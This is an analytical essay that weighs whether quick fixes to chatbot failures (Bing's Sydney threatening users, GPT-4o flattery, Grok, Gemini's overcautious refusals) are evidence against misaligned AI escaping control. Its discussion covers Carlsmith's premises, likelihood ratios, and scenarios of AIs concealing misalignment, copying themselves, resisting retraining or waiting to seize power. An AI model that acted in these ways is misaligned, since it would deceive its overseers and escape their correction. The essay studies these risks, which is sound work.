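# Corrected AI failures since 2023 as evidence about whether misalignment escalates unchecked

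## The premise at issue and two readings of the corrected failures

AI misalignment is behaviour that an AI system's developers and users did not intend and that comes from the system's goals or dispositions, not from a lack of ability. Since 2023 several well-known systems have misbehaved in public in ways that look like misalignment. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users in February 2023. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users excessively. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Each time the company changed the system or withdrew the offending version within days.

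Some people take this record as a reason to doubt that misaligned AI would ever gain enough power to take control from humanity. Others reply that it shows only that weak systems are easy to correct. Judging between these readings requires an exact statement of the claim the record is supposed to count against, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has supplied.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what would happen if they gained power over people. Carlsmith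 calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists their figures from May 2023 beside his own. In both columns, each percentage assumes that all the premises above it are true.

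| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% |
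| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future. | 95% | 40% |

The corrected failures are supposed to undermine the fifth line, the scaling premise. Carlsmith gives it 40% because he weighs two considerations. He thinks a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the loss of all human power and need not lead to it. But he also thinks a world that has already let AI systems do that much damage is in serious trouble.

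His six numbers multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. He warned against relying on any of these figures, because the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for each premise.

The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely to arrive than Carlsmith did, and harder to align. They still put the overall risk at 1% because they were much more optimistic about what would happen afterwards. Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics, and the rest from the fourth and fifth, which concern whether people would contain power-seeking systems. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters, since their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such long-range questions is less proven. The forecasters' optimism cannot rest much on the record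 of corrected failures, because they gave these numbers two years before the GPT-4o and Grok episodes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated 3% to 4% in the Alignment Newsletter, and also attributed most of his difference from Carlsmith to greater optimism about possible remedies.

### Power-seeking, correction and warning shots

Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price behaves in an unintended way but pursues the right objective. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and mistakes like the trading system's to an employee giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell the two apart in every case. This matters for chatbots because it can be hard to tell whether an ugly reply came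 from an objective at all.

Misaligned power-seeking is narrower. A system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, again because of a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and people may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be if it hacked into more computers to work out how to keep that one town supplied, or if it resisted engineers' attempts to take the grid away from it. His other examples include making backup copies of itself, acquiring money, misleading people about its goals and interfering with attempts to retrain it.

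Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice such behaviour and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. The word can also cover other unwanted behaviour that people stop in time. In his easy example, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his hard example, a system has hacked into computers around the world and copied itself onto an unknown number of them. People may be unable to get rid of the second system even if everybody knows about it, so correction requires the means to stop a system as well as the ability to notice it.

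A warning shot is a visible, limited failure of a weaker system that gives evidence of a danger in stronger ones. Carlsmith meant, more specifically, power-seeking by systems that are weak by later standards but already strategically aware, whether it appears in ordinary use or in a contained test where researchers try to provoke it. He would include an AI agent that lies to its overseers or breaks out of a closed environment, but he thought false statements from GPT-3, an early language model, would not qualify as warnings of the most worrying kinds of power-seeking. By that standard, it is doubtful that the Bing, GPT-4o and Grok episodes were warning shots. They gave evidence about how well companies control what their chatbots write, and much less about what a strategic system would do with an opportunity to gain power.

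Carlsmith also distinguishes repairing one system from the wider changes a failure may prompt, which he calls corrective feedback loops. Regulators might pass new rules, companies might recall products or change their safety practices, and governments might reach international agreements. His precedent is nuclear power, which the United States and other countries cut back partly because of well-publicised accidents (a reduction he thinks plausibly did more harm than good). A company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot without prompting any of these wider changes, in which case other companies' systems stay the same.

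### The two readings

The case for taking comfort from the record runs as follows.

1. Since 2023 people have noticed the misbehaviour of AI systems and fixed it quickly.
2. So they will probably notice and fix later misbehaviour too.
3. So misaligned power-seeking is unlikely to grow until nearly all humans lose power, and the scaling premise is probably false.

The reply starts from the same events.

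1. People could fix these failures because the systems were weak.
2. The scaling premise concerns strong systems, which may be able to hide what they are doing, or to resist.
3. So the record is little evidence about whether people would correct strong systems, and the scaling premise stands roughly where it stood before.

The first can be called the reassuring reading and the second the weak-systems reading. The reassuring reading, if correct, makes the scaling premise less likely, while the weak-systems reading, if correct, only removes that reason to doubt the premise. Someone who accepts the weak-systems reading still needs separate grounds for thinking the premise likely. Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that weaker systems are easier to correct, put the premise's probability below 50%.

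One person can also accept parts of both readings. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives only a 30% chance that humans could identify a misaligned human-level AI and stop it from taking over the world. The forecaster had become more hopeful over the preceding year because dangerous incidents had arrived gradually and both laboratories and officials had reacted to them. The estimate is still low because, in the forecaster's view, developers would most likely fail to catch a rogue superintelligence in time. These are one person's judgements, but they are consistent, since someone can be encouraged by past corrections and still expect the decisive one to fail.

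### What a repaired chatbot can bear on

The chatbot episodes involved a milder kind of behaviour and less damage than the fourth premise describes, and that premise stands between them and the scaling premise.

The fourth premise requires power-seeking. Flattery is misaligned on most accounts, since users did not ask for it and it serves them badly, but a flattering model need not be trying to gain anything. The same is true of a chatbot that praises a dictator. A threat comes closer to power-seeking, because coercion is one of the means to power that Carlsmith lists. But a chatbot that writes a threat in one conversation has not shown that the threat is part of a plan.

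Carlsmith thinks ordinary misalignment makes later power-seeking likely in sufficiently capable planners. Under his instrumental convergence hypothesis, an APS system that plans in pursuit of a flawed objective will by default also have some tendency to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Whether it acts on that tendency depends on its capabilities and circumstances. He observes that few people found billion-dollar companies, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also says this step is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. His later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to seek power involves much more complicated trade-offs.

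In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the step from misalignment to catastrophic power-seeking. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would already be misaligned, he points out, but it would be very different from an agent that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that defenders of the argument for catastrophe must show that AI agents would want power to an extreme degree and lack such restraints. He finds no existing example of a system whose goals have gone wrong that comes close to showing this.

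His argument counts against treating chatbot failures as a sign of a coming takeover. It also weakens the reassuring reading, though he does not draw that conclusion. If the failures never involved power-seeking, fixing them cannot show that people are good at stopping it.

Rose Hadshar kept the two kinds of evidence apart for similar reasons in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. One AI player in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. She found no public example then of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. That finding is now out of date, given the 2026 incidents that *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites, such as AI agents breaking out of closed test environments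 and OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever their motives, such agents resemble what the fourth premise describes far more closely than any chatbot does.

The corrected failures also fall short of the premise in the damage they caused. Carlsmith sets the threshold at $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. By the estimates he cites, the Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion, which is below the threshold, while Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Many smaller incidents could reach the threshold together, provided that they were incidents of power-seeking. The chatbot episodes embarrassed their makers and upset or misled some users, but the damage was far below this threshold.

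The scaling premise is conditional. Carlsmith's 40% is his estimate for the case where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. By then correction has failed, repeatedly or once on an enormous scale, and the question is whether people recover. When a company repairs a chatbot within days, that condition, which is the fourth premise, has not been met, so the repair does not test the scaling premise directly. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims, a change that he flags. In that form the fifth, the scaling premise, can look like a forecast that AI problems will get out of hand, and every repaired chatbot can look like weak evidence against it.

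The episodes can still bear on the scaling premise indirectly, as evidence of how the people and companies who would have to correct failures behave, for example how quickly they act when a fix costs them money. They bear more closely on the two premises before it. The third premise depends partly on whether flawed systems get past their developers and into use. Carlsmith gave it only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many power-seeking problems before release. The problems with Bing's chatbot, the GPT-4o update and Grok became public after release, which should lower confidence in ordinary testing, but only a little, because these were failures of manner and content, and a laboratory might well test harder for power-seeking.

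Correction is central to the fourth premise. Carlsmith's first reason for thinking it might be false was that he expected a good number of warning shots beforehand, so it could come true only if people had failed to respond to them adequately. Someone impressed by the speed of the repairs therefore has some reason to lower Carlsmith's 65% for this premise, to the extent that repairing a chatbot resembles responding to a warning shot. Halving it would reduce the total from about 5% to about 2.6%, with the 40% for the scaling premise unchanged.

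## What a record of corrected failures can show in principle

The less surprising a chatbot's repair was, the less it should change anyone's mind. If people would almost certainly have fixed the chatbot whether or not they could control a much stronger system, the repair is hardly evidence about stronger systems. Probability theory makes this exact and helps show where the reassuring reading and the weak-systems reading disagree.

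### The likelihood ratio

Take two hypotheses. According to hypothesis A, people will go on correcting AI systems successfully as the systems grow stronger. According to hypothesis B, correction works only below some level of capability. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds on A after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

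odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A) ÷ P(evidence if B)

When the ratio is 1, the evidence changes nothing, however vivid it is.

The numbers in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Each row starts with someone who thinks A and B are equally likely.

| Evidence | Probability if A | Probability if B | Odds on A multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
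| People correct 20 failures of weak systems | 0.98 each | 0.95 each | 1.9 | 65% |
| The same, with equal probabilities | 0.95 each | 0.95 each | 1 | 50% |
| People correct 1 failure near the critical level | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| People fail to correct 1 weak system | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 29% |

Correcting one weak system multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so it takes about 35 such corrections to match one correction near the level where B predicts trouble. One weak system that people could not correct outweighs all twenty successes, and the combined evidence would leave the person at about 43%.

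In its pure form, the weak-systems reading is that corrected failures are equally probable whether or not stronger systems will escape control. A company can replace a chatbot on its own servers just as easily in either case. The reassuring reading requires corrections to be more probable if stronger systems will stay under control. They may well be a little more probable, because correction depends partly on people. Companies that ignored the failures of weak systems would probably also be slow to correct strong ones, so prompt repairs are some evidence about how people will respond to failures in stronger systems.

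Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the twenty corrections are independent evidence. If companies made every repair in the same way, by changing software that they completely controlled, the twenty cases are mostly the same evidence. If they were worth only five independent cases, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.2, and a probability of 50% would become 54%.

To connect the example to the scaling premise, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the premise has a 10% chance of being true if A holds and a 70% chance if B holds. Someone evenly split between A and B then gives it 40%, which happens to be Carlsmith's figure. Twenty corrections of weak systems would lower it to about 31%, and a single correction near the critical level would instead lower it to 25%. An even split gives A more weight than it should, because the premise already assumes that correction has gone badly.

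### The limit from zero failures

The record can also be used to estimate how often failures go uncorrected. Suppose that thirty AI failures have occurred and that people corrected all of them. This would not show that uncorrected failures are very rare. If one failure in ten went uncorrected, thirty corrections in a row would still happen about 4% of the time. The usual convention rules out only rates that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, which leaves 9.5% as the highest plausible rate. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by setting the upper limit at 95% confidence to about 3 divided by n after n cases with no bad outcome. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failures, all corrected, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

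The true rate may be far below this upper limit, but the limit still matters when a single uncorrected failure could be irreversible. If 10% of failures go uncorrected, the chance that at least one in ten failures does is about 65%.

The calculation also holds only if future failures resemble past ones. Carlsmith argues that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because more strategic systems can better anticipate being caught. If so, the sample over-represents failures that people can correct, and collecting more such cases would not remove that bias.

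### Failures that nobody noticed

A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it, and people cannot correct failures they have not noticed. Suppose AI systems fail 100 times, and people notice 60 of the failures and stop 57 of those. The record then shows a success rate of 95%, while the true rate is 57%. The record measures how often people stop the failures they notice, but not what share of all failures they notice.

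The public record also leaves out successes, because companies presumably find and fix many faults before release without announcing them. Probably few conspicuous failures of popular chatbots go unnoticed, since many people read the output and some of them publish the strange parts. Slight flattery, or a consistent slant in advice, could go unnoticed for much longer.

The problem gets worse if AI systems become better at concealment as they become more capable. Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots from more capable systems, whether or not anyone has learned to align them, because they can better predict what behaviour humans are looking for and which attempts to gain power humans would detect. People might then conclude that they had solved the earlier problems, or that earlier systems misbehaved only because they were not intelligent enough. He also thinks a misaligned agent already in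 use, with long-term aims, might behave well for years because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk, then change course when, for example, other AI systems had thrown society into disorder.

A long run of good behaviour by such systems would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people would see it whether the systems were aligned or hiding misalignment. Pessimists cannot treat it as proof of hidden misalignment either, and someone who treats visible failures as a sign of danger cannot consistently treat their absence as an equally strong sign of danger.

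### Whether gradual progress gives notice

One hopeful answer is that systems capable of a little concealment will come before systems capable of a lot. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this case in a podcast interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He argued that if advanced AI spreads gradually through the economy and politics, people will probably meet mild versions of any deep safety problem before extreme ones. Important systems will fail without destroying the world, which will give institutions time to prepare. He admitted that foresight does not guarantee action, citing climate change, but thought it much better to see a problem coming than to be surprised by it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he also hoped that developers would not press on with systems that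 kept failing in alarming ways.

Events since 2020 have supported the first part of this argument, because mild failures came before severe ones and people noticed them. But hypothesis B also predicts mild failures that people notice and correct, since it allows correction to work up to some level. The record is therefore better evidence that progress has been gradual than that control will last.

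Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that deception is a special case. He would count a deception failure as a warning shot only if a deployed model caused obvious real-world harm, not if researchers caught a model deceiving them in a laboratory. He expects no such warning by default, because a model that wanted to take control would wait until it could succeed. If developers had missed the deception during training, many deceptive systems might then act together.

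Even if the anger of a ship's crew builds slowly, the captain may get no warning from small failed mutinies, because mutineers have every reason to keep quiet until they can win. Carlsmith makes the related point that if AI systems learn early to judge whether a bid for power would succeed, the period of clumsy, open attempts might be short or never happen, even though their other abilities improve steadily.

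Others reply that schemers make mistakes, and that the most overconfident one acts first. Suppose, again for illustration, that a thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation a takeover needs, and that their estimates are normally distributed around the right answer, ten, with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will typically be about three and a half years, so one system will probably act much too soon, fail and alert everybody to the rest.

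But with only three systems guessing independently, the lowest guess will typically be more than eight years. The argument depends on many systems judging separately, and copies of one model would tend to share an estimate. Hubinger's position is therefore strongest if a few closely related models do most of the world's work. Even a premature attempt helps only if people take it seriously, and a system that badly misjudges its chances is also likely to carry out its plan badly.

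### Protection from staged use and from rivals

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations won't let an AI system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power.

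If adoption works like this, corrections should be far more informative than the chatbot repairs, because at each stage people would be correcting a system only slightly weaker than the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with evidence that high-stakes adoption has been slow. They compiled about 50 uses of machine predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safer self-driving car companies also did better commercially. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

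Regulators were slow to act on social media, and its harms were hard to trace to a particular product, whereas a crash is easy to trace to a car. Misaligned power-seeking could resemble either case. A system that attacked a company's computers might be identified as quickly as a faulty car, but one that quietly accumulated influence would leave nothing as obvious as a crash.

Their own examples also show that flaws can pass through the early stages. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction. In another of their examples, the developers of Bing's chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns.

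The paperclip robot gets caught because it doesn't try to avoid it. A strategic system might pass every stage by behaving well until the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and organisations can keep safeguards outside the model, such as financial controls. This position is reasonable, but it depends on the prediction that detection will keep pace with concealment, and failures in which nothing was concealed can't test that prediction.

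Leopold Aschenbrenner relied instead on rival powers keeping each other in check. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report written at Open Philanthropy's request, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave the scaling premise 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage, so they disagreed mainly about what people would do afterwards. He argued that competition and institutions restrain China and Amazon, even though both are powerful agents whose aims differ from those of humanity as a whole. A misaligned AI would likewise face governments, companies and many other AI systems, including specialised ones for defending computer networks. In the worst case, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy data centres.

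Carlsmith replied, in comments on the review, that AI systems might restrain each other without leaving humans in control, just as no single human rules the world but humans as a whole have far more power than chimpanzees. He imagined several AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that were about as powerful as one another and far more powerful than any human institution. He also doubted that the failures would be independent, because if nobody had learned to align such systems, everyone who built one would be building a misaligned one. Finally, he thought that some systems might escape without taking over. For example, a program that copied itself across the internet and quietly made money might become another problem that the world lived with.

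Aschenbrenner's comparisons with states and companies are weak evidence for choosing between A and B when judged by the likelihood ratio. States and companies consist of people, and their rivals have roughly equal abilities, so competition would restrain them whether or not it could restrain something much more capable. His argument is stronger for the intermediate period, when human institutions and their tools can still compete with misaligned systems. Carlsmith accepted that humans might hold such advantages for a while, but saw them mostly as a temporary fix. Aschenbrenner conceded that his optimism would fail if AI improved explosively from a low starting point, or if many systems deceived people in the same way for years. He thought such long deception somewhat implausible, because the systems would have to seem harmless through extensive testing and years of use, and rival militaries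 would all have to adopt them.

### From a warning to a solution

Noticing a failure does not solve the problem behind it, which is Carlsmith's first reason for doubting that warning shots will be enough. If developers penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The observed behaviour then improves while the cause remains, and the developers lose the evidence of it.

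In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if AI alignment can be solved the way engineers solve most problems, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds where this method fails. Hidden problems are among the most basic ways for it to fail, because engineers cannot improve what they cannot see. He distrusts training that rewards a model for behaviour its human judges like because he thinks it makes problems less visible.

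On this view, a history of successful repairs is normal in both kinds of world until the method stops working. Critics object that Wentworth divides the worlds too sharply. A training technique may remove some faults and hide others, so success depends on whether it removes enough in the number of attempts available. That number is limited even when progress is slow, because each new generation of systems brings somewhat different problems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether careful steps could lead from an AI that accepts correction in situations similar to its training to one that accepts correction everywhere. The paper leaves the question open, but describes an attempt to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and probably doomed to fail.

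Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think companies are not learning enough from their failures for trial and error to work. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire and changed the spacecraft. An AI company, they write, retrains its model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. They don't expect a dramatic warning to change this, because they believe a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attack that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a biological weapon,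 companies could say the AI had been too stupid to see through the trick and that the solution was to build a smarter one.

Yudkowsky also argues that at some point an AI will be strong enough for a failure to be irreversible, so alignment has to work on that "first critical try". It does not follow that earlier failures teach nothing, since engineers can learn from weaker systems to the extent that the causes of failure carry over to stronger ones. But the argument does expose a difficulty in gathering evidence, because the most informative test is also the most dangerous one to fail. In the illustrative table, one correction near the critical level was worth about 35 easy ones as evidence, but if B is true, people would fail to make that correction seven times out of ten.

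People may also disagree about whether they have received a warning. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition nothing terrible happened, so what one person calls a warning another calls a minor bug. Many people found the Bing chatbot's threats funny because it plainly could not carry them out. Adults laugh at a small child's threats for a similar reason, but they also know that nearly all children grow into moral adults, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Branwen thinks later patches left the underlying problem in place, and reports that similar personas appeared in other companies' models.

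*The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how early alarms can make later ones harder to raise. The most easily alarmed person raises an issue too early, and others rightly dismiss it but keep dismissing it after the technology has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

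Branwen's point weakens arguments on either side that only count warning shots, but it does not make the weight of evidence a matter of temperament. If people write down in advance how probable an event would be under A and under B, those probabilities determine how strongly the event favors one over the other, whether or not it looks funny at the time. People may still disagree about the probabilities, but they will be able to say where they disagree.

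Even a clear warning might not stop developers. Carlsmith still has doubts because some would continue, either because they thought the risk lower than others did or because they accepted it for profit or power. Decades of warnings have not solved climate change, partly because so many parties contribute to it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus was forming by the 1980s.

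Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that corrective feedback loops could be enough. AI failures might grow more serious while people could still contain them, and each one might lead to stricter rules. Countries have sometimes given up attractive technologies. Nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and societies have refrained from human cloning mainly on ethical grounds. Aschenbrenner thought people were, if anything, too cautious. In 2020 no country deliberately infected volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines faster, although he believed that this could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. Carlsmith replied that many countries still permit gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example, since such research largely continued even after a pandemic that some people suspect began in a laboratory.

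Both histories are relevant, but neither settles the question. Feedback loops work only if people can see failures and have time to correct them, and rapid progress would take away that time. They also have to overcome what Carlsmith and others call the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. If the tax is high and countries do not coordinate, careful developers fall behind careless ones, and one company's lessons do little to protect everyone else.

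### Four tests of a correction

A correction helps decide between A and B to the extent that it would have been less likely if control had a ceiling. Four tests identify the corrections that can do this.

1. **The system could have resisted.** A chatbot cannot prevent its maker from replacing it, so the replacement is equally easy under both hypotheses. In Carlsmith's examples, shutting down a system that has merely tried to open a Bitcoin wallet would normally fail this test, while removing a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world would pass.

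2. **The failure was not easy to see.** When users publish the bad output within hours, the company has learned little about its ability to find a fault that a system conceals. A discovery counts for more if people had to search for the fault. Researchers can also plant faults deliberately and measure how many the monitors find, which supplies the number that ordinary records lack, namely how many failures there were to notice.

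3. **People removed the cause.** Restoring an earlier model may remove a newly introduced cause without anyone understanding it, and training against one bad answer may leave the tendency behind it intact. Passing this test requires an explanation of why the system failed, and a check in situations that the repair did not specifically address.

4. **The fix lasted as capability grew.** Hypothesis B is a claim about what happens to stronger systems, so this test bears on it most directly. If a fault stays away through several more capable generations, A becomes more likely, provided that the later models are not simply better at concealing it. Good answers to the original test questions cannot rule that out, because a model may recognise them. Researchers need new situations, and preferably some way of examining the model that does not depend on its answers.

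## Chatbot failures that were reversed within days

The view that misalignment gets corrected before it escalates rests mainly on four episodes, involving Bing, GPT-4o, Grok and Google's Gemini, which generated images of Black Nazi soldiers in 2024. How strongly the companies' quick responses support that view depends on what caused each failure, who noticed it first and whether the fix addressed the cause.

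### Bing's Sydney

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot, built on a language model from OpenAI, in its Bing search engine. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, soon got it to disclose its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. He published a screenshot. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*.

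The chatbot also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. It told a journalist at The Verge, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams. Its conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, reached the paper's front page. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot told Roose that it loved him, that he was not happily married and that it wanted to escape from the search engine.

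Microsoft blamed long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, it wrote that after 15 or more questions the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, added in public posts that the software did not mark clearly enough who had said what. A language model continues the text it is given, so in an argument it would write the next angry line, sometimes one that should have come from the user.

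If this explanation is right, much of Sydney's hostility came from confusion, which is a lack of ability rather than misalignment in Carlsmith's sense. That would also weaken the claim that Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, made to TIME that Sydney was a "warning shot". But confusion does not explain why ChatGPT, also built on an OpenAI model, was much less likely to insult people. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that it would take time to reduce bizarre and inaccurate answers. On that account, the decision to release a model that needed more training was at least part of the cause.

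On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day (a turn is one question and one reply). It justified the limits in another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also stopped answering some questions that it had answered a week earlier, including technical questions about its own rules (Fortune, 2023).

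The cap kept users out of the long conversations in which the model misbehaved, but it did not change how the model behaved in them. It was a symptom fix, a change that stops the observed behaviour and leaves its cause in place. Parakhin acknowledged this, describing the cap as "just the fastest" way to deal with the problem.

Users wanted long conversations back, and Microsoft began to loosen the cap four days after imposing it. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gives the new limits as 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March Microsoft raised the limits to 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). By 25 March the limit was 20 turns per conversation, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats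 per session and day limits* (2023), four times the original cap set five weeks earlier.

The 20-turn limit was higher than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, so the company presumably trusted other changes it had made to the system. Even so, *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April document on its safety measures, listed the turn limit as the remedy for what it called "conversational drift", and the company was still evaluating other approaches.

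According to the same document, Microsoft began red-teaming OpenAI's model, or deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, in the late summer of 2022. Its experts then put the Bing product through many more rounds before the launch. They missed the behaviour that users found within a week. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that announced the first loosening, said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate conversations. The company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

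A user in India had apparently encountered these failures already. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not verify the replies independently, but they resemble what Roose and others saw. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature with that codename, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020. Parakhin said the system had run in several markets for a year without a complaint of this type, which Gupta's post contradicts if it is genuine. Ben Schmidt, a data researcher who drew attention to the post, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on.

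Detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to stop it discovers it. Microsoft imposed the cap ten days after the public launch, but 86 days after Gupta's complaint.

Gwern Branwen argues that Microsoft's patches left the fundamental problem in place, and also that the Sydney character has spread. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he points out that articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney are now on the web, where later models learn from them and chatbots with web search can retrieve them. The most striking imitations he found came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which lacks the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He expected companies' finished products to contain the character too, but to reveal it only under heavy prompting, so people would say the user had provoked it.

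These samples are weak evidence that the original fault survived, since a base model can imitate a famous character on request if its training data describes that character. They do show that Microsoft could repair its own product without removing Sydney from other companies' training data.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users circulated pictures it had made of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. The images went viral in the week of 19 February, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

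A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show people of several ethnicities in response to requests such as "football players", because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as soldiers of a particular army in a particular year. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

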